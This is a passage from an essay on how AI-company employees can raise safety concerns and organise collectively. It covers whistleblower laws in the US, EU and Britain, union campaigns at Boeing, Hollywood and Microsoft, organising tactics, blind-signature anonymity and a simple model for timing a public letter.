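An employee who believes that a model is dangerous may not have time to build a campaign. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four promises:

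- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter has no legal force. The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would leave employees to judge when internal channels had failed.

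A California law known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives employees some protection. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They can't punish an employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, among others. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what they have done about the report.

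SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out most of an AI company's staff. They cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected legal violations. SB 53 does not protect contractors or disclosures to the press. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so SB 53 would not have helped Google staff who objected to the Pentagon deal.

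The law could protect the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 only if their jobs and disclosures met these conditions. Someone who warned colleagues on an internal forum might have no protection, even if the law would have covered a report of the same danger to the attorney general.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as staff, and would protect reports about serious dangers to public safety or national security even if no law had been broken. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and receive double back pay. The bill would not protect someone who went straight to the press. If Congress does not pass it before the current term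 ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Whistleblowers who go public normally keep their protection only if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger or a risk of retaliation. The directive doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of a listed law, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

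Britain has no law specifically for AI whistleblowers, but its general whistleblowing law covers more people than SB 53. Since 1999 it has protected workers, including agency workers, who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety and that doing so is in the public interest. The danger need not be illegal or in Britain. Workers need no minimum period of service, and compensation has no limit. They can report to their employer or, on slightly stricter conditions, to a regulator on an official list. A disclosure to the press must meet several further tests, and the worker must usually have already raised the matter internally or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

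The same law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism could not stop a former employee from making one. But a general argument that the company should not supply armies might not count as a disclosure of information, and an employee who assumed it did would be taking a legal risk.

The table shows how the law would probably treat five acts by an ordinary employee. In Britain, "ordinary dismissal law" means that once the employee has served the qualifying period, the employer must have a fair reason for the dismissal and follow a fair process.

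| Act | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Petition on pay | Protected, with or without a union | Protected from the first day if it is a union activity at an appropriate time; otherwise ordinary dismissal law |
| Petition on a military contract | Uncertain; stronger if it concerns the signers' own duties | Probably protected if a union organises it at an appropriate time; a claim based on belief may also help |
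| Sit-in | Usually unprotected if people occupy someone's office or refuse to leave | Little protection beyond ordinary dismissal law |
| Refusal of a task | Usually unprotected if the employee keeps doing the rest of the job | Usually a breach of contract; protected from dismissal if part of a lawful official strike or similar action |
| Report of a safety danger | Depends on the state, the employee's job and who receives the report | Protected if made to the employer with reasonable belief; stricter tests for regulators and the press |

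## What keeps a campaign going in high-skill work

A campaign can last longer than its members stay in their jobs. The union drive at Google DeepMind began in early 2025 and still had no ballot date in December 2026. By then Sofia Liguori, one of its supporters, had resigned. A campaign this long has to replace people who leave, tire or get fired. Few campaigns at AI companies have lasted long enough to provide examples of how to do this, but other skilled workers have kept theirs going for longer.

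| | People | Length | Main demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers and technicians, 2000 | About 17,000 strikers, out of some 22,000 the union represented | 40 days | Guaranteed raises, a bonus, no cuts to benefits | Guaranteed raises, a bonus of up to $2,500, no charge for health insurance premiums |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 11,500 | 148 days | Higher pay, minimum staffing, limits on AI | Gains that the union valued at $233 million a year, staffing rules, AI terms |
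| Doctors in training at Elmhurst Hospital, New York, 2023 | About 160 | 3 days | The same pay as colleagues at a partner hospital | An 18% raise over three years |
| Microsoft's game developers and testers, 2022–2026 | Nearly 4,000 in unions by August 2026 | Two to three years of bargaining for a first contract | Pay, remote work, job security, limits on AI | Contracts for some groups, but large layoffs in 2026 |

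### Boeing's engineers

Boeing gave its machinists a 10% bonus in 1999 and then offered its engineers and technicians nothing similar. About three-quarters of the workers represented by the engineers' and technicians' union went on strike, even though membership and dues were voluntary and the union had struck only once before, for a day.

The strike hurt Boeing quickly because the company legally needed some of the strikers. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises some of a manufacturer's engineers to certify on its behalf that an aircraft meets safety rules. With many of these engineers on strike, Boeing missed dozens of deliveries, which delayed payments because airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery.

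The strike suggests that well-paid professionals with almost no history of striking can hold out for weeks. But no law requires a particular researcher's signature before an AI company releases a model. A company's own safety policy may require some teams to sign off, but managers can change the policy or the team.

### Hollywood's writers

The Writers Guild of America bargains with the major studios as a group, so its members stopped work for all of them at once. A studio could not give the work to a rival's writers, because they were on strike too. Actors began their own strike in July and halted most of the remaining filming. By the Guild's estimates, its original proposals were worth $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike was worth $86 million, and the final deal was a little below halfway between them.

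The contract's AI terms set out what a studio can do with the technology:

- It can't credit AI as a writer, or use AI output as "source material" in a way that reduces a writer's pay or credit.
- It can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may do so if the studio agrees.
- It has to tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

The writers and studios did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that video game performers later struck for almost a year before reaching a tentative deal that also included AI "guardrails".

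Staff at an AI company could ask for terms like the writers' to protect their own jobs, such as notice before a model takes over part of their work. Those terms would be a poor precedent for a ban on military customers, because they don't limit whom a studio sells to. AI companies also don't bargain jointly, so a strike at one would help its rivals.

### Doctors in training

American hospitals employ newly qualified doctors, called residents, for three to seven years of training. A union of residents therefore loses between a seventh and a third of its members every year just because they finish training. Yet the largest such union, the Committee of Interns and Residents, dates from 1957 and grew from about 17,000 members in 2020 to more than 40,000 in 2025. It has permanent staff, and its contracts stay in force when the doctors who negotiated them leave, so new residents join a union that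 already exists. By contrast, people who join an AI company after a petition may never hear about it.

This is the best evidence that high turnover need not end a campaign, but it applies to unions that have already won recognition. Residents also have a stronger reason to fight for better conditions where they are, because it is hard to change hospitals partway through training. An AI researcher who dislikes an employer can usually go to another one.

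### Microsoft's neutrality agreement

Microsoft's game studios are the closest comparison to an AI company, since their unions include salaried software engineers. In 2022 Microsoft needed competition authorities to approve its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) had raised concerns about the deal, but in June it signed a neutrality agreement with Microsoft and came out in favour of the purchase.

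Microsoft (2022) promised to stay neutral if staff wanted a union, and to let them discuss it with colleagues and organisers and keep their choice private. An arbitrator would quickly settle any dispute the two sides could not resolve. Workers could sign a card or vote confidentially instead of holding a government election, and a neutral third party would oversee the process, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA and Microsoft Announce Historic Labor Neutrality Agreement*. Testers at Raven Software, an Activision studio, had voted for a union the month before, after Activision repeatedly tried to delay their election.

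Microsoft's neutrality agreement made it much easier to form a union. More than 3,500 people in the company's Xbox division have unionised since 2022, CWA reports. In October 2025, nearly 400 staff on Blizzard's online platform, Battle.net, voted to unionise just before the agreement expired, according to Aftermath's *Battle.net Workers Unionize As Microsoft Neutrality Agreement Expires*.

Microsoft's neutrality agreement did not make contracts much easier to win. Aftermath's *Almost Three Years After Neutrality Agreement* reports that testers at the Microsoft subsidiary ZeniMax unionised in 2023, but by spring 2025 talks had stalled over remote work and outsourcing, and 94% of voters had authorised a strike. The testers ratified a contract in June 2025. Testers at Blizzard's offices in Albany and Austin ratified theirs in January 2026, more than two and a half years after the Albany group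 began bargaining, according to CWA District 6's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft* (2026).

Staff at an AI company could seek a similar agreement when their employer needs public approval, for example for a merger. At other times they would have much less to offer in return. Once the purchase closed, Microsoft no longer needed the union's support for it, which may be one reason the agreement expired.

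### The layoffs of 2026

On 6 July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would cut 1,600 jobs at Xbox, and 3,200 in total over the next year (DeMotte 2026, *Union workers rally against Xbox layoffs, fight for protections at Richardson protest*). On 15 July the Communications Workers of America filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, accusing Microsoft of including more than 400 union members in the layoffs without negotiating (Law360, *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*). The union also alleges coercion and breach of contract (Engadget, *Microsoft accused of unfair labor practices*).

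Three groups of testers already had contracts that set rules for layoffs, including severance pay. Microsoft had to negotiate with the other unions over the effects of the cuts (Valentine, 2026, *Xbox Unions Have Asked To Negotiate Layoff Terms For Months*). The CWA argues that Microsoft also had to bargain over the decision to make the cuts, because it could choose whether to make them. Bargaining over the decision would have let the unions propose alternatives, such as moving people into vacant jobs at other studios.

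The 400 members are a quarter of the first 1,600 people to lose their jobs. That does not show Microsoft singled them out, which would depend on whether union members made up a smaller share of the division. The charge is also unproven, and the current NLRB has been dismissing more union charges. But even if the union wins, the case shows that recognition can't prevent layoffs.

Recognition helped improve the terms. In September 2026, nearly 1,900 Blizzard staff ratified contracts after two years of bargaining. For 14 months after a layoff, union members have the right to be recalled to open positions in any Blizzard bargaining unit, CWA reports. They also get four extra weeks of severance pay, and the company must bargain over its use of AI at work. In June, union members had told Valentine that Xbox resisted recall rights for testers, but that the larger developers' unions might win them.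 Those unions did, though public anger over the layoffs may also have helped.

### A grievance that most colleagues share

Campaigns last longer when the problem affects most of the staff and doesn't go away. Chris Myles, a senior engineer at Blizzard, told Aftermath that he joined the union effort after watching return-to-office rules push out long-term colleagues. Staff deal with such rules every week. But a military contract may have no visible effect on most employees once the company has signed it, and many don't object to it.

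Organisers can add a grievance that more people share. At DeepMind, the lifetime ban on criticising Google could anger staff who have no strong opinion about the Israeli army. But an employer can remove a popular grievance without conceding much, as Google has started to do with the ban, and organisers might then lose the people they recruited mainly over that issue.

### Knowing what the company can't do without

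Boeing's engineers and the technical staff at The New York Times both had rare skills, but only the engineers controlled something their company needed immediately. They could stop deliveries, whereas the Times website kept working when its technical staff struck during an election.

Being essential can also limit what staff are willing to do. Hospitals need medical residents every night, but a long strike could harm patients, and American law requires ten days' notice so that hospitals can arrange cover. Some AI staff would face the same problem. The people who monitor a company's models for dangerous behaviour may be among the hardest to replace, but stopping work could endanger the public they want to protect. They could instead refuse to approve a new release while they kept monitoring the existing models.

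### Trust between colleagues

Organisers disagree about whether people need to meet in person to trust one another. One told Sum and colleagues that employees are less willing to strike with people "they're not shoulder-to-shoulder with on a daily basis". Another belonged to an organising committee spread over nearly 20 countries and trusted its members completely, despite never having met two of them. Some people interviewed by Kapoor and colleagues said remote work helped them reach co-workers in other offices.

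Trust can evidently develop online, but perhaps only in a small group that talks constantly. Getting hundreds of people to strike together is probably harder if most have never met. Organisers at AI companies have an advantage here because many of the researchers share a few large offices. An engineer told Sum and colleagues that the essential skill was holding one-to-one conversations, which software engineers don't learn on the job.

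### Members outside the core team

Contractors helped keep The New York Times' website running during the strike, which is a practical reason to organise them. The testers at ZeniMax had another reason, since some of their teammates had worked there for years as contractors without paid sick leave, and Microsoft was outsourcing more of the testing. A company has less need to settle with its own employees if it can send their work to cheaper, unorganised staff.

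But a broad union is harder to hold together. A former union organiser asked Sum and colleagues what solidarity means when people's conditions differ so much. Contractors also remain easier to remove. In *Communications Workers of America Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Against Lionbridge*, CWA alleges that Lionbridge, a Microsoft supplier, laid off an entire 160-person team in Idaho in retaliation for organising.

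Battle.net's staff formed two unions, one with about 300 engineers, designers and managers and another with about 80 people in testing, translation and customer support. The September 2026 contract covers both, along with Blizzard's other unions. AI researchers and contractors could likewise organise separately and coordinate their demands, though this would be harder because the two groups usually have different employers.

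### Money and legal help

*Worker-to-Worker Organizing Goes Viral*, an article based on more than 200 interviews and 500 survey responses, argues that volunteers can spread a campaign faster and more cheaply than paid union staff. It cites a former union president's estimate that organising one private-sector worker costs more than $3,000, and research that found unions did better with at least one paid organiser per 100 workers. The Amazon Labor Union relied on ten to fifteen volunteers, who each gave 30 to 40 hours a week. It raised over $200,000 online and used part of the money to cover Chris Smalls's living expenses after Amazon fired him.

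According to the article, online donations and volunteer lawyers are likely to run short as campaigns grow, so large unions should still pay for more of the work. The hours involved would also burn out most people with a full-time job.

AI staff could raise more money than warehouse workers could. If 300 people each gave 1% of a $300,000 salary, they would collect $900,000 a year, enough to pay three dismissed colleagues their full salaries. Knowing about the fund would make it easier for others to take a risk. The fund would do less for someone who stood to lose $2 million in unvested shares, and it could not replace a visa sponsor.

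### Allies outside the company

Outside supporters help most when they control something the employer needs. The Communications Workers of America's support was valuable to Microsoft while regulators were reviewing its purchase of Activision Blizzard. During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, many unionised drivers refused to cross picket lines, which made filming harder.

Sympathy alone has less effect. More than 800 people joined rallies against the Xbox layoffs in August 2026, and a protest post on Microsoft's feedback site gathered over 4,000 votes, according to CWA's *Save Our Game Workers* (2026). Neither reversed the cuts. A large customer threatening to switch suppliers would probably help AI staff more than a petition with many signatures.

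### Action across companies and borders

Staff who fear that a rival will take the work need to organise at the rival too. Hollywood writers did this through one union and one set of negotiations. American competition law generally lets employers bargain jointly with a union over pay and conditions. A pact among AI companies to refuse a particular customer might break the law, so staff would run less legal risk by asking each company for the same right to refuse work.

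Unions have had some success working across borders. The CWA held its August rallies in the United States and Canada in the same week. Its Canadian branch is also taking legal action over the layoffs, and *Bethesda accused of breaking Canadian labor laws with Montreal layoffs* (Washenko, 2026) reports on the dispute at one studio there. But each country has its own legal procedure, so winning a case in one doesn't protect staff in the other.

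Leaving out foreign colleagues can damage a campaign. One union organiser told Sum and colleagues that the union did not involve overseas staff because American law kept them out of the bargaining unit. Management then portrayed the union as hostile to overseas staff, which helped to defeat it. DeepMind's organisers have a similar problem, since union recognition would cover staff in London while many of the people who build Gemini work in California.

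### Secrecy and openness

Organisers need to tell colleagues about a campaign to win their support, but without alerting management. In one campaign that Kapoor and colleagues studied, management found out early. Coordinated arguments against the campaign appeared, and the company began to fix problems it had ignored, just before the organisers went public. Employees may welcome the improvements, but the organisers lose their best arguments and the element of surprise.

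Secrecy also leaves the work to fewer people. One organiser controlled access to all the campaign's documents because nobody else had time. The organiser wanted to let more colleagues in so that they would feel responsible for the campaign, but feared a leak. Another group chose to be open, even though this made them more vulnerable, because "people trust it more".

Organisers often can't avoid the employer's systems altogether because they rarely have everyone's personal contact details. Many used the company's messaging service to send a vague invitation to chat, then moved the conversation elsewhere. Deleting messages protects people if somebody gains access to the group, but it can also destroy evidence. One organiser kept screenshots of what managers had written to help prove any retaliation.

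Even a campaign's list of supporters is a risk. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that organising effectively was impossible without such data, but that coworkers can find it intrusive. That organiser preferred to store the data locally. Others used Unit, an app for signing union cards, which shut down in March 2023. One interviewee had distrusted Unit because venture capitalists funded it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the list of names and the timing secret while sharing the aims and reasoning widely. Going public too early exposes a small group, but waiting is also risky because, as one organiser found, "it's hard to keep people engaged for months and months". Growing too fast can also exhaust organisers, who have to welcome and train the newcomers.

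### How verified anonymous signing works

Employees can sign some letters anonymously if they prove that they work at the company. In the simplest version, the signer shows a work badge to someone the organisers trust or replies to that person from a work email address. That person checks the proof and adds "anonymous" to the public list. The 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided" offered this kind of anonymity.

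Employees who sign anonymously can still be exposed, because whoever verifies the signatures knows who they are. A hacker could steal the list of names, a court could demand it, or the person checking it could leak it. Using a work email address also leaves a record on the employer's servers.

With a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982, organisers don't need a list that links names to signatures. They confirm that someone is an employee and approve a secret number without seeing it. The employee later uses that number to sign the letter.

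The method relies on remainders after division. In this toy example, the organisers publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep 7 secret.

1. The employee picks a secret number, 5, and a second number, 2, to disguise it. They calculate 5 × 2³ = 40, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 7.
2. The organisers check the employee's badge. They raise the number they received to the power of their secret number, which gives 7⁷, and send back the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 28.
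3. The employee divides 28 by the disguising number, 2, to get 14.
4. The employee connects anonymously and submits the pair 5 and 14. Anyone can check the pair, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The organisers know they approved the pair, since only someone with the secret number could have produced it. But they never saw 5 or 14 and can't tell whose pair it is. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the organisers' secret. Each employee gets only one approval, so nobody can sign twice.

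Anonymity doesn't fully protect signatories. If nine members of a ten-person team sign and the letter lists teams, managers can make a good guess at who signed. To prove retaliation, a dismissed employee in the United States usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected that they were organising, which is harder if their name was never public.

Anonymous signatures on a letter do less for a campaign than named ones. In Granovetter's threshold model, they can persuade people who are waiting for a certain number of colleagues to sign, but not those waiting for a particular person they respect. Organisers can't ask an unknown signer to talk to two teammates or join a strike. Management may also take the letter less seriously if it can't tell who signed.

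### A letter now or six months of recruiting

At a hypothetical AI lab with 1,000 staff, 60 want a right to refuse military work. They could publish a letter today or spend six months quietly recruiting.

If the organisers recruit, they can approach 120 colleagues a month, and a third of those join. Each month, 5% of supporters drop out because they leave the company or get tired. Each person approached has a one-in-500 chance of telling management. The company responds to any letter by dismissing three signers at random.

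| | Letter now | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues approached | 0 | 240 | 720 |
| Supporters | 60 | 132 | 256 |
| Chance that management hasn't heard | 100% | 62% | 24% |
| Each signer's risk of dismissal | 1 in 20 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 85 |

Waiting six months makes each signer much safer, but the campaign will probably leak before then. The group should therefore have a letter ready from the start, so that if management finds out in the fourth month, the group can publish it at once with nearly 200 names.

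Suppose that a letter now has a 15% chance of winning the right to refuse. A letter after six months has a 35% chance if the campaign stays secret, and 20% if a leak forces the group to publish early. The chance of success from waiting is then:

**0.24 × 35% + 0.76 × 20% ≈ 24%**

The 24% chance from waiting is better than 15% only if the company can still be persuaded in six months. If *f* is the chance that the decision is still open then, waiting is better when *f* × 24% is more than 15%, so *f* must be above about 64%.

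A general right to refuse work would probably pass that test, because the lab could grant it at any time. A contract that the lab plans to sign next month would not, so in that case the 60 should publish now and offer verified anonymity to colleagues who want to join them.

The answer also depends on how well colleagues keep secrets. If one in 100 people talks instead of one in 500, the campaign has only a 30% chance of staying secret for its first month, and quiet recruiting gains very little. The model is probably also too optimistic about the later months, because organisers normally start with the colleagues most likely to agree. In both cases, a shorter recruiting period looks better. In a campaign for the right to refuse work, the 60 could recruit for two months and then decide whether to continue. By then they would have more than doubled their number, with a better-than-even chance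 of staying secret.
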